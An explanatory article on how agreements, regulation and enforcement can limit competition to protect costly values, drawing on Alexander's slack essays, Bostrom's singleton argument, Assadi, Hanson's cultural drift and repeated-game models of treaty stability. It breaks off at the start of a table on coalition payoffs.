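# Deliberately limiting competition to protect costly values: agreements, regulation and enforcement

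## What slack is and why competition removes it

Rivals sometimes agree to compete less hard than they could, and sometimes a government makes them. For example, laws cap the working week, regulators set a fishery's total catch below what the boats could land, and nuclear powers have signed treaties that limit their warheads. Many of these rules come from the worry that unlimited competition wears away things that people care about but that do not help anyone win, such as rest, safety margins or a clean river. Economists and political theorists have long asked whether such rules can hold when each party stands to gain by breaking them. More recently, philosophers have asked the same question about the long-run evolution of intelligent life and the settlement of space.

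These rules protect what is usually called *slack*, the room to spend resources on something other than winning and still survive. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz introduced this use of the word. Ruby's *Slack*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as the "absence of binding constraints on behavior". Mowshowitz mostly had individuals in mind, such as people with a free evening and some money in the bank. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to whole populations under selection, the process by which types that grow or survive better become a larger share of the population, whether or not anyone chooses it.

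A *costly value* is something people value for its own sake, even though pursuing it makes them less competitive. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) compares people who hold such values to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans when others could do it more efficiently. The things he lists that might be outcompeted include humour, love, art, sport and friendship.

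### The animals that need three mutations to see

Alexander's main example is a planet of eyeless animals. To see, an animal needs three eye parts, which have to evolve in order, each through its own series of rare mutations. One or two parts are useless without the rest, and an animal must eat 1% more food for each part it carries. An animal with all three would outcompete the others, but an animal with only one or two is slightly worse off than its neighbours with none.

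Suppose competition on this planet is perfect, so that fitness alone decides which animals survive. Every animal with only one eye part dies, and sight never evolves. If competition is looser and luck matters more, a few animals with the first part live long enough to have a descendant with the second, and eventually one with the third. The sighted animals then take over. Alexander adds that a planet with no competition at all would not do much better, because sight might appear there by chance but would never spread.

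Alexander does not offer this as biology, and he notes that on Earth each step towards the eye probably brought its own advantage. The example illustrates slack very clearly, but it can mislead because the eye eventually brings a competitive advantage, and leisure may never do so. A commenter on the essay, phi, made a related point about academic tenure, one of Alexander's examples. A tenured researcher can use the freedom for a slow and difficult project, or for video games. Later victories can justify slack that works as an investment, but slack used for a costly value can be justified only by the value itself.

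It is also unsettled which values are costly. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) describes the fear that extreme competition would eliminate leisure, beauty and even consciousness. But it leaves open whether any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent would be conscious, in which case competition would preserve consciousness. One commenter reads Beren Millidge's talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* as going further and suggesting that competition might favour love, play and curiosity, though the commenter disagrees. The argument below applies only to values that don't help their holders win, since those that do need no protection.

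### How a cost of one per cent adds up

Take two types that start with equal numbers. In each generation the second type, which spends a little on some costly value, leaves 99 descendants for every 100 that the first type leaves. The ratio between them therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each time, and after *t* generations the second type's share of the population is

0.99^t / (1 + 0.99^t).

The results for this cost, and for one a tenth as large, are as follows.

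| Generations | Share at a cost of 1% | Share at a cost of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 47.5% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 27% |
| 5,000 | effectively zero | 0.67% |

If the disadvantage were ten times smaller, the decline would still happen, but about ten times more slowly. It can happen without anyone attacking anyone else or noticing that they are competing. The number of years it takes depends on what is reproducing. Five hundred human generations of 25 years each take 12,500 years, but business practices can spread between firms much faster.

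A type's share of the population can fall while its numbers grow. If the faster type grows by 2% per generation and the slower one by just under 1%, then after 500 generations the slower type is about 130 times as numerous as at the start but makes up less than a hundredth of the population. If instead the territory holds only 10,000 individuals, the slower type is down to about 65 by then and is probably extinct by generation 1,000. Bostrom also distinguishes shrinking to a tiny share from dying out, but he counts both as disasters because the other type ends up with nearly all the resources either way.

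The erosion is this complete only because the calculation assumes that the cost never changes, that no shock hits the faster type harder, and that no one joins the slower type from outside, by birth or conversion. It also assumes that both types share one territory, with no refuge for the slower one, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out.

Another of Alexander's imaginary planets shows what happens when two of these assumptions fail. Once an eon, a solar flare kills every animal without magnetic shielding, but shielding reduces reproduction by 1%. Between flares, the unshielded animals crowd out almost all the shielded ones, and a few shielded animals remain only because mutation keeps producing them. If one birth in a million among the unshielded yields a shielded animal, the shielded share settles at roughly the mutation rate divided by the 1% disadvantage, or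 one in ten thousand. When the flare comes, the species has to rebuild from those few, if there are enough of them, and then the shielded share starts to fall again. A shock like this protects a costly trait only if it returns before selection has finished removing the trait. With flares every fifty generations, a population that began half shielded would still be 38% shielded when the next one struck, and would survive easily.

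### Slack by accident and slack on purpose

Most slack in nature comes from the failure of one of those assumptions. Alexander gives three examples, none of which anyone arranged. After a disaster kills most of a population, the survivors have more than enough for dozens of generations. A dead whale sinks and feeds whatever lives nearby. A population on an island can be small enough for chance to spread a gene to every member.

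Bostrom explains modern prosperity similarly. The world economy has long grown faster than the world's population, partly because humans reproduce slowly and partly because people in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium because our preferences formed in an environment that no longer exists and selection has not yet adapted them to the present one. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects that people who want many children, or whose culture favours large families, would make up a growing share of the population. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. If population growth overtook economic growth, incomes would fall back towards subsistence, eliminating the slack.

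*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an earlier and better-known essay, lists excess resources and physical limits among the things that restrain destructive competition. Alexander expects technology to weaken them. He also lists coordination, which, unlike the others, people can set up because they want what it protects. Tenure is deliberate slack of this kind. So were the high tariffs that, by Alexander's account, protected Japan's carmakers while they learned their trade after the Second World War. Both were meant to produce better competitors later. A rule that protects a costly value for its own sake is harder to justify to a rival, and somebody gains by breaking it.

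### Why it is hard to hold back alone

A party that cares about leisure can always hold back alone and accept slower growth, and the table above shows what it gives up by doing so. If its rivals also care about leisure, they would all be better off holding back together. But they face a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party gains from doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

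Alexander's example comes from the strategy game *Civilization*. Rome and China are neighbours, and each can either build, by investing in pottery, trade and learning, or rush, by putting everything into axes and attacking. If both build, both grow strong. If only one rushes, it conquers the other and takes the continent. If both rush, they exhaust each other and fall to civilizations across the ocean that chose to build. Alexander gives no numbers, so the payoffs below are illustrative, with Rome's listed first.

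| | China builds | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rome builds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rome rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China builds, Rome gets 3 points by building and 4 by rushing. If China rushes, Rome gets 0 by building and 1 by rushing. So rushing earns Rome one more point whatever China does, and the same goes for China. Both rush, and each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3 by building. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

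The two players can sign a peace treaty, but without a penalty for breaking it, the numbers in the table stay the same. Rushing after signing is *defection*, breaking a shared limit to gain an advantage over those who keep it, and it still earns more points than building. If anyone who rushes loses two points, rushing yields 2 against a builder and −1 against another rusher, so building becomes the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above one point would work, provided it is actually imposed. Somebody has to watch for violations, judge them and punish them, and the resources this takes are the *enforcement cost* of the limit.

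Geography can also remove the dilemma. On a large enough map, China has high walls and longbows by the time the Roman axemen arrive, so rushing is no longer worthwhile. Rivals who are far apart, or who can defend themselves with few resources, may not need a treaty.

A treaty also works only if both sides dislike the outcome they are heading for. Carlsmith argues that discussions of destructive competition often fail to distinguish two cases. In an arms race, each side would prefer that both had smaller arsenals, so both could gain from an agreement. But a rival might want growth and consumption for their own sake (Carlsmith calls such value systems "locust-like"). The other side then has nothing to offer it, and any limit has to be imposed. In terms of the table, China would prefer rushing to anything a treaty could bring.

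### Commons, free riders and Hardin's remedy

With many parties, the same logic produces the overgrazed pasture that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share land, and each extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grass, spread evenly over all ten herders. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.2, and so comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2, and so ends up 1 worse off. If only one adds an animal, that herder is a *free rider*, who benefits from the others' restraint without holding back.

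Free riding can undermine costly values even when everyone shares them. In Bostrom's example, a million people might all want beings who enjoy life for its own sake to exist in the distant future. Each sees that a single contribution makes no noticeable difference and spends the money on something else, so such beings disappear, although everyone would have preferred to pay for a fund to preserve them. Governments competing for business can enter a similar *race to the bottom*. One lowers a tax or relaxes a standard to attract firms, and its neighbours follow for fear of losing theirs. The firms may end up roughly where they were, while every government has less revenue or weaker standards.

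Hardin doubted that appeals to conscience could limit population growth. He argued that people who heed an appeal to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it, so those who respond to such appeals will become rarer over generations. This is the same erosion calculation, with conscience as the trait that reduces reproduction. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning taxes and penalties that most of the people affected accept because the penalties bind everyone else too. Society does not rely on asking bank robbers to be responsible, and he thought it should not rely on such requests to protect other commons either. He was thinking mainly of laws. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later replied with cases of users who wrote and enforced their own rules.

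### Who holds the limit

Equals can coerce each other into keeping an agreement. Rome and China watch each other's borders, and the only punishment either faces is what the other can inflict. If that is enough to keep both in line, they have a *self-enforcing agreement*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, even without a higher authority to compel them.

State regulation works differently because the state has authority over the rivals and can fine or jail them. Companies subject to the same laws can rely on the courts instead of having to trust each other. But a state can enforce its laws only within its borders, and it also competes with other states.

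The remaining possibility is a coordinator so dominant that no competitor is left outside. Alexander imagines an "Evolution Czar" who would order every animal on the flare planet to grow its shield, ending the cycle of mass death for a sacrifice of 1%. Bostrom calls such an arrangement among intelligent beings a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a government. Real cases often mix these forms. A treaty among a few great powers is an agreement among equals for its members, but it looks much more like domination to a small country that never signed it.

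### Unregulated margins

Whoever enforces a limit also has to decide what it covers. Alexander retells a laboratory experiment in which scientists divided insects into subpopulations, killed off any group that grew too large and moved the groups that stayed small to better conditions. They hoped to breed insects that had fewer young. Instead, they bred insects that ate one another's offspring, which left room for more of their own without raising the total. The limit worked in a narrow sense, since the cannibals could keep their groups small. But an insect still gained by having a larger share of the next generation, and the rule blocked only one way to get it.

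An *unregulated margin* is a dimension of competition that a limit does not cover and to which rivalry can move. Rome and China might agree to keep no more than a thousand axemen each. If the reward for conquest is unchanged, each has a reason to spend the savings on better axes, or on horses or spies once a second treaty covers axes. Whether the first treaty was worth signing depends on where the rivalry moved. Both sides gain if they end up competing over who has the finer temples, but they would have been better off without the treaty if they end up poisoning each other's wells.

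## The argument that only a single top-level power can preserve costly values

A national law can stop domestic firms from competing in some harmful way, but it does nothing about rivalry between nations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that if unguided evolution is heading toward a terrible outcome, only a singleton (a single top-level power) could change its course, because any smaller power has competitors of its own.

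He does not claim to know that evolution is heading there, but he wants to undermine the belief that life will keep moving in a good direction because it has produced ever more complex and conscious creatures so far. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the exceptions.

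### How everything of value could disappear

Bostrom's first scenario starts with uploads, which are minds run as software from a sufficiently detailed brain scan. An upload can copy itself almost instantly and hire parts of other minds. It might first rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to make decisions about its personal life. Each step makes it more productive. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves correspond to the hobbyists in the earlier comparison, and they fall behind.

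The resulting economy could be enormously rich and contain nobody who is conscious. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations, which most people value only for the sake of the human beings in them. He admits that roughly human-like minds might be the most efficient, for instance if an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. But the limits of human neurology shaped human minds, and those limits would no longer apply.

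In his second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but the way of life that wins is endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Competition might preserve dancing and jokes, since evolution gave us them in the first place. A common explanation is that they work like a peacock's tail, as signals of health or ability that are hard to fake, and future minds may still have things to prove to each other. Bostrom thinks this is possible but doubts that we can rely on it. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, and uploads may reproduce without them. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly, if that were possible, would also take fewer resources than a display, and lenders today similarly prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. A signal can also consume a lot of resources without being worth anything in itself. He mentions the potlatch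 ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth.

Strict property rights would not solve the problem either. They might let the hobbyists keep everything they own, but their rivals would still take most of the *cosmic commons*, the unclaimed matter and energy of space that is open to whoever arrives first.

### Why Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban

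Bostrom calls preventing ruthless types from appearing a "non-starter" as a complete solution. Error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate random copying mistakes, but new types also come from learning, growing up and new combinations of modules. Preventing all of these might require a society that forbids experiment altogether, which he considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would still allow laws against particular dangerous creations, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

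The remaining option is to change the financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise whole minds. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because it would let outsourcing continue where it brings the greatest returns. He also doesn't want to eliminate the hobbyists' competitors. Robots that own property but feel nothing might reduce the hobbyists' share of the world's resources and still leave them with more in total.

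Bostrom's free-rider problem, described above, is one reason to doubt that the hobbyists could simply pay for their own way of life. Another is that richer competitors might rob them, or lobby governments for laws that take their wealth. The hobbyists' own descendants may also change their minds. If one in a thousand abandons the hobbyist life in each generation and nobody joins, only 37% of the original share is left after 1,000 generations, even with no difference in growth.

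Suppose, for example, that the outsourcers and the hobbyists each own half of a country's wealth, and that the outsourcers' wealth grows by 3% a year and the hobbyists' by 1%. A yearly tax of 1% on the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the hobbyists, would bring both groups' growth to 2%. If the tax costs nothing to collect, the hobbyists keep their half for as long as it lasts.

### Selection returns one level up

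The country as a whole now grows by 2% a year, while a neighbour with no hobbyists grows by 3%. Bostrom's key premise is that selection will now work on the two countries as it used to work on their inhabitants. A power that adopts a protective policy falls behind powers that don't, unless the policy also happens to maximise productivity. He adds that a government might foresee this and drop the policy long before anyone overruns the country.

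How fast the country falls behind depends on how much it protects. The table compares it with a neighbour that started at the same size, using the same growth rates and a tax just high enough to hold the hobbyists' share steady.

| Hobbyists' share of wealth | Country's yearly growth | Size relative to neighbour after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 82% | 38% |
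| 1% | 2.98% | 98% | 91% |

So the premise implies that a country spending on costly values will lose ground, but not how fast. A country that devotes half its wealth to a costly value is in trouble within a century. One that devotes a hundredth of its wealth has lost less than a tenth of its relative size after five centuries, and much else could happen to both countries in that time. Bostrom has much faster competitors in mind, such as uploads, which could double their numbers in days. If each "year" in the table were a week, 500 of them would pass in under ten years.

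A singleton avoids this problem because it has no neighbour that could grow faster and take advantage, however heavily the singleton taxes the outsourcers. Challengers could still arise from within, so the tax, or a ban on the most dangerous types, would have to protect the singleton as well as the hobbyists.

### What counts as a singleton

According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

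The strangest candidate for a single top-level power is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, everyone else benefits from joining, and it may spread to the whole world without a ruler. Elsewhere, Bostrom also lists a stable alliance of leading powers as a candidate.

Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative. He says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, so it is nearly true by definition that only a singleton can solve a problem that needs global coordination. An argument is still needed to show that protecting costly values requires global coordination, and that a smaller group could not hold out on its own. The definition does exclude an ordinary treaty whose members can leave whenever they like, because such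 a treaty cannot prevent threats to its own existence.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, mainly because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. He also accepts that a bad singleton could become a permanent global tyranny.

### Competition between groups can also protect slack

In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander considers the same two levels but is more hopeful, because competition at the upper level has produced rules that restrain competition at the lower one. A cell in an animal's body would leave more copies of itself if it divided without limit, as cancer cells do. But animals whose cells behave this way die, so selection among animals has favoured genes that restrain cells. Some of these genes make damaged cells destroy themselves, and others build an immune system that kills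 cancerous cells.

Alexander finds the same arrangement in companies, which fire people who do no work, and in countries, which jail thieves. The arrangement needs shared rules and a punishment that makes it in each member's interest to follow them. Foxes have no such rules, so they keep breeding until they run out of rabbits. The arrangement works best when groups with better rules outlast the others or become models for them.

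Rules of this kind can protect slack as well as cooperation. A researcher without tenure who is reviewed every year does best to publish a stream of fashionable papers. Alexander suggests that if tenured staff use their freedom to make important discoveries, their university might become famous and others might copy its rules, but he expects politics and resistance to change to get in the way. Competition also mattered in his story of the Japanese carmakers, whose better methods spread only because American tariffs were low enough for their cars to sell there.

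He concludes that systems with two layers can produce their own slack, "if having slack would be a good idea". That is a large condition, because a good idea here means one that helps the group win. Imagine two universities that both give their staff every Friday off. At one, people spend the day on long research projects, and at the other they garden. The first university rises in the rankings and others imitate it. The gardeners may be getting more out of their Fridays, but that gives their university no competitive advantage. Group competition would likewise protect Bostrom's hobbyists only if their hobbies made the group stronger.

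The insects that turned to cannibalism in Alexander's retelling were flour beetles, and the experiment's results, published in 1976, were more mixed than that. Some of the groups bred for low numbers did eat more of their young, but others matured more slowly or had fewer offspring. Restraint could evolve through selection among groups because the experimenter decided which groups to reward. This made the experiment more like Bostrom's tax than like competition among universities.

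### Assadi's three ways out

A costly value that makes its group weaker could still survive if competition between groups stopped or lost its force. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi looks for the conditions under which that could happen. He calls the outcome to be avoided an *evolutionary future*, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad.

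His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so the farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Probably few of them would have voted for the change if anyone had been able to hold a vote.

A world government is one of three conditions that Assadi says could in principle prevent an evolutionary future, because it could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Countries might form one by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15% could leave it with nearly all of it. The government would also have to last, and even a million years would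 be only a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

Strong coordination among many parties could preserve costly values without a ruler. Assadi points to the campaign against the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a sign that states can sometimes coordinate this way. The main difficulty is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed territory without fighting. That country is now stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

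Each of the two countries could deposit money that it would lose by breaking the agreement, or they could jointly build machines to enforce it. But a jointly built machine could contain a hidden flaw that allows one country to cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look trustworthy to expert readers but still be possible to fool. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as genuine warheads, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons that it had secretly kept.

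If defence is much easier than attack, nobody needs to coordinate. Some of the Andaman Islanders still live by foraging, and Assadi suggests that the sea long protected them because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Something similar might happen in space, where the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. A group that cares about costly values could then compete as hard as anyone until it was safe, and pursue those values afterwards.

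The real disagreement with Bostrom is over this third condition. Sufficiently binding coordination would count as a singleton under his broad definition, but a world of separate, secure fortresses would not.

### Putting a number on it

If an evolutionary future is bound to happen when all three conditions fail, then it is at least as likely as their joint failure. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

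Assadi gives no estimates of his own. With invented figures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.25. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out first, it falls to 0.23. The figure is a lower bound because a world government might exist and do nothing about the problem. To get it below 1%, a person would have to put all three probabilities at about 0.2, or be about 99% sure that one particular condition will hold. He argues that few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

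The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition decides everything when the three conditions fail. Someone who thinks this is only 50% likely would halve the bound to about 13%. There are reasons to doubt the assumption, some of them in Assadi's own paper. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he considers a competitive disadvantage, and they have not disappeared. Religions and constitutions have kept features for centuries without obvious competitive benefit. The conditions can also be partly met. Countries with fairly good defences and a few treaties that mostly hold might preserve a value that is only a slight competitive disadvantage for a very long time, though neither the defences nor the treaties would be enough alone.

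Assadi replies that the present may be a poor guide. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage. If progress slows, selection will catch up. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could also bring the return to subsistence that Bostrom describes.

Both are claims about how strong selection will be, which no analysis of the concept of competition can settle. Philosophical argument can identify arrangements that would be enough to protect a costly value if somebody built and maintained them. But whether the value would disappear without them depends on how much of a disadvantage it is, how quickly the competitors reproduce and how often circumstances change. Bostrom and Assadi have no measurements of these things for the distant future, and both present their scenarios as possibilities.

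### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection on cultures is already too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays adapted only if it has many varieties and the bad ones fail often enough to keep up with how fast the world changes and how fast the culture changes by itself. Otherwise, its norms move away from those that would help it survive, which he calls *cultural drift*.

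Hanson argues that selection among cultures worked well three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed the ones that had gone wrong. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite culture that spans the world. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures rarely die. Hanson believes that firms and technologies are still under healthy selection, because people can easily try new ones. He worries about shared norms, which are hard for anyone to change alone, and sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that these norms have drifted.

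Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to nearly stop. Small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over. A group of half a million that doubled every twenty years would pass 16 billion in three centuries. He can think of ways to make selection stronger again, such as splitting the world into isolated societies or bringing back poverty, war and disease, but he admits they would do severe harm.

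Hanson lists leisure and democracy among the things we probably got from drift, so he and Bostrom may be describing the loss of the same costly values. In Hanson's version, people enjoy these values for a while because selection is weak, then lose them when a more fertile culture replaces their own.

His worry also counts against the singleton, which would remove the last outside check on a culture. Bostrom concedes much of this. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can leave or copy a more successful neighbour, and other states may overtake it. None of that could happen to a singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it.

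*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, agrees with him that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that it will collapse. Hanson's forecast relies partly on work by the economist Charles Jones, who shows how a shrinking population could end growth but says his results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He grants that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive in time. The essay calls this too pessimistic given recent progress.

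Another reply, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, argues that if the Amish replace a culture that has stopped having children, selection is working exactly as it should, and the change is a loss only to people who like the present culture. Hanson agreed in the comments and said he takes an outside view to show those people that what they value is in danger. That seems a fair answer, but it turns his warning into an argument for protecting particular values, which stronger selection could also destroy.

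*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that the wish to keep parts of a culture in defiance of selection may be what is killing that culture. Hanson's list includes leisure and democracy, but also drug addiction and needlessly complicated law, which few people would miss. A society that got rid of the last two could have more leisure and still hold its own against its rivals.

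## Mathematical models of when an agreement to compete less holds

Rome and China played their game only once, but real rivals usually meet again, so each can punish the other later for breaking an agreement. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two rivals earn 3 points each in a round when both hold back and 1 each when both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets 0. Each rival plays a strategy called Grim, holding back until the other defects and then defecting in every later round.

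A point next round is usually worth less to a player than a point now. The *discount factor*, δ, measures how much less. If δ is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the round after that is worth 0.81. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Holding back is at least as good when

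3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

A defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so a player who values the next round less than half as much as this one does better by defecting. This relative value is called the discount factor. For other payoffs, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is the gain from defecting alone (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection (here 5 − 1).

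In standard theory, an agreement can be sustained once this threshold is met, and exceeding it by a wider margin makes the agreement no safer. Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* reports experimental evidence for the more intuitive view that agreements with a higher threshold are harder to sustain.

The discount factor δ can be low because players are impatient, because rounds are long or because the whole relationship may break down before the next round (Heitzig 2026, *Does the grand coalition form?*). With yearly rounds, a discount rate of 5% and a 10% yearly risk of breakdown, δ is about 0.86.

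### Cheating that nobody sees

The calculation so far assumes that the other player notices after one round. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheat collects 5 points in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 0.5.

If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, δ must be at least 0.71 for the agreement to hold, rising to about 0.87 for five rounds and 0.93 for ten. Slow detection gives the cheater more rounds of profit and delays the punishment, so an impatient player hardly cares about it. With the 10% risk of breakdown above, the agreement holds if cheating stays hidden for four years but not for five. Without that risk, it would hold even if cheating stayed hidden for thirteen years. Rivals whose relationship may soon break down therefore need quicker inspections than rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades.

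Cooperation can survive even if some players learn of cheating late. In a three-player example in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009), cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3 if everyone sees every move at the end of the round, and at least 0.414 if two of the players see each other's moves a round late. With more players and longer delays, the requirement never exceeds 0.5, provided that at least one other player sees any cheating immediately. That player's retaliation alone reduces the cheater's score to 2 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. Sufficiently patient players can generally cooperate, and *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends this result to cases where news arrives after random delays.

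Players may also suspect cheating where there was none. A firm that loses customers may have been undercut by a secret price cut or may just be having a bad month, so firms that punish every suspicious sign will sometimes punish innocent partners. In the experiment in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, players with poorer information colluded less. They mostly fell back into ordinary competition and did not use the threats of retaliation that the theory relies on.

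*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested the effect of speed directly by having pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. When they could see and answer each other's moves almost instantly, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, the rate was less than half that, and with a single round it was close to zero. In further sessions, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds got shorter.

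This fits the prediction about speed, although the usual theory says that both players should defect throughout a game with a known end. Friedman and Oprea favour the explanation that, when moves are quick, a player loses very little by defecting slightly too late and a lot by defecting far too early. Their experiment changed both how fast players could see moves and how fast they could respond, so it cannot separate the two effects.

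### What deterrence costs

When a court or regulator punishes violations, the rivals no longer have to do it themselves. A party that weighs its expected gains and losses will keep to a limit if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a hundred workshops have to close on Sundays. Opening secretly would earn a workshop 1,000, and the fine for it is 20,000. An inspection costs 200 and always detects whether the workshop is open. With five random inspections each Sunday, the expected fine is 1,000, the same as the gain, so the regulator needs six to make opening unprofitable. Those six cost 1,200 each Sunday. If fines were lower, the regulator would need more inspections.

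| Fine | Inspections needed | Cost per Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 26 | 5,200 |
| 1,500 | 67 | 13,400 |
| 900 | no number is enough | – |

If the day off is worth 100 to each workshop, or 10,000 in all, enforcing the limit with a fine of 1,500 costs more than the day off is worth. A very high fine reduces the number of inspections needed, but a workshop with 4,000 in the bank cannot pay a fine of 20,000. Fining innocent workshops also weakens the deterrent, because a workshop then risks the fine even if it stays shut. Between states, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets.

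Nobody can fine a sovereign state in this way, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but the accused does not have to defend itself there, and no one can make it accept the punishment. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing.

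### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The threat of permanent retaliation looks much less convincing once the players can talk. If one of the two rivals defects by accident, under Grim they would each earn 1 point a round forever, when they could agree to start again and earn 3. Both would prefer to forgive, and a player who expects forgiveness has no reason to fear the threat.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore also requires that punishers not prefer to renegotiate. A strategy called Getting-Even can meet this requirement. The offender must hold back while the other player defects, for as many rounds as it cheated. The punisher earns 5 points in each of those rounds, so it does not prefer to renegotiate. A player that cheats once gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the threat did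 not have to be believable.

The problem gets worse with many countries, and more patience doesn't solve it. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back loses 3 but provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten hold back, each comes out 7 ahead. If one cheats and the other nine punish it by defecting while it makes amends by holding back, each punisher gets only 1, so they would much rather forgive it.

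Barrett thinks that staying out of a treaty is a bigger problem than cheating on one. Under customary international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they sign, but they don't have to sign any. A member can't harm the others more by cheating than it would by leaving, so a threat that is enough to keep states from leaving will generally also keep them from cheating.

### Who would sign, and who would leave

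Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models. One solves jointly for how many countries sign, what the treaty requires and what non-signatories do. The other is a repeated game in which members can renegotiate. Both suggest that treaties can do little when many countries share a problem.

In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) ask whether a coalition is stable as well as profitable. An agreement is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists first used these tests to study price cartels.

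Barrett's FAO report applies the tests to ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Cleaning up benefits all ten equally, but each country's costs rise with the square of its effort. Countries that join the agreement choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. With no agreement, each country gets a payoff of 3,800.

| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | All ten get in total |
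|---|---|---|---|
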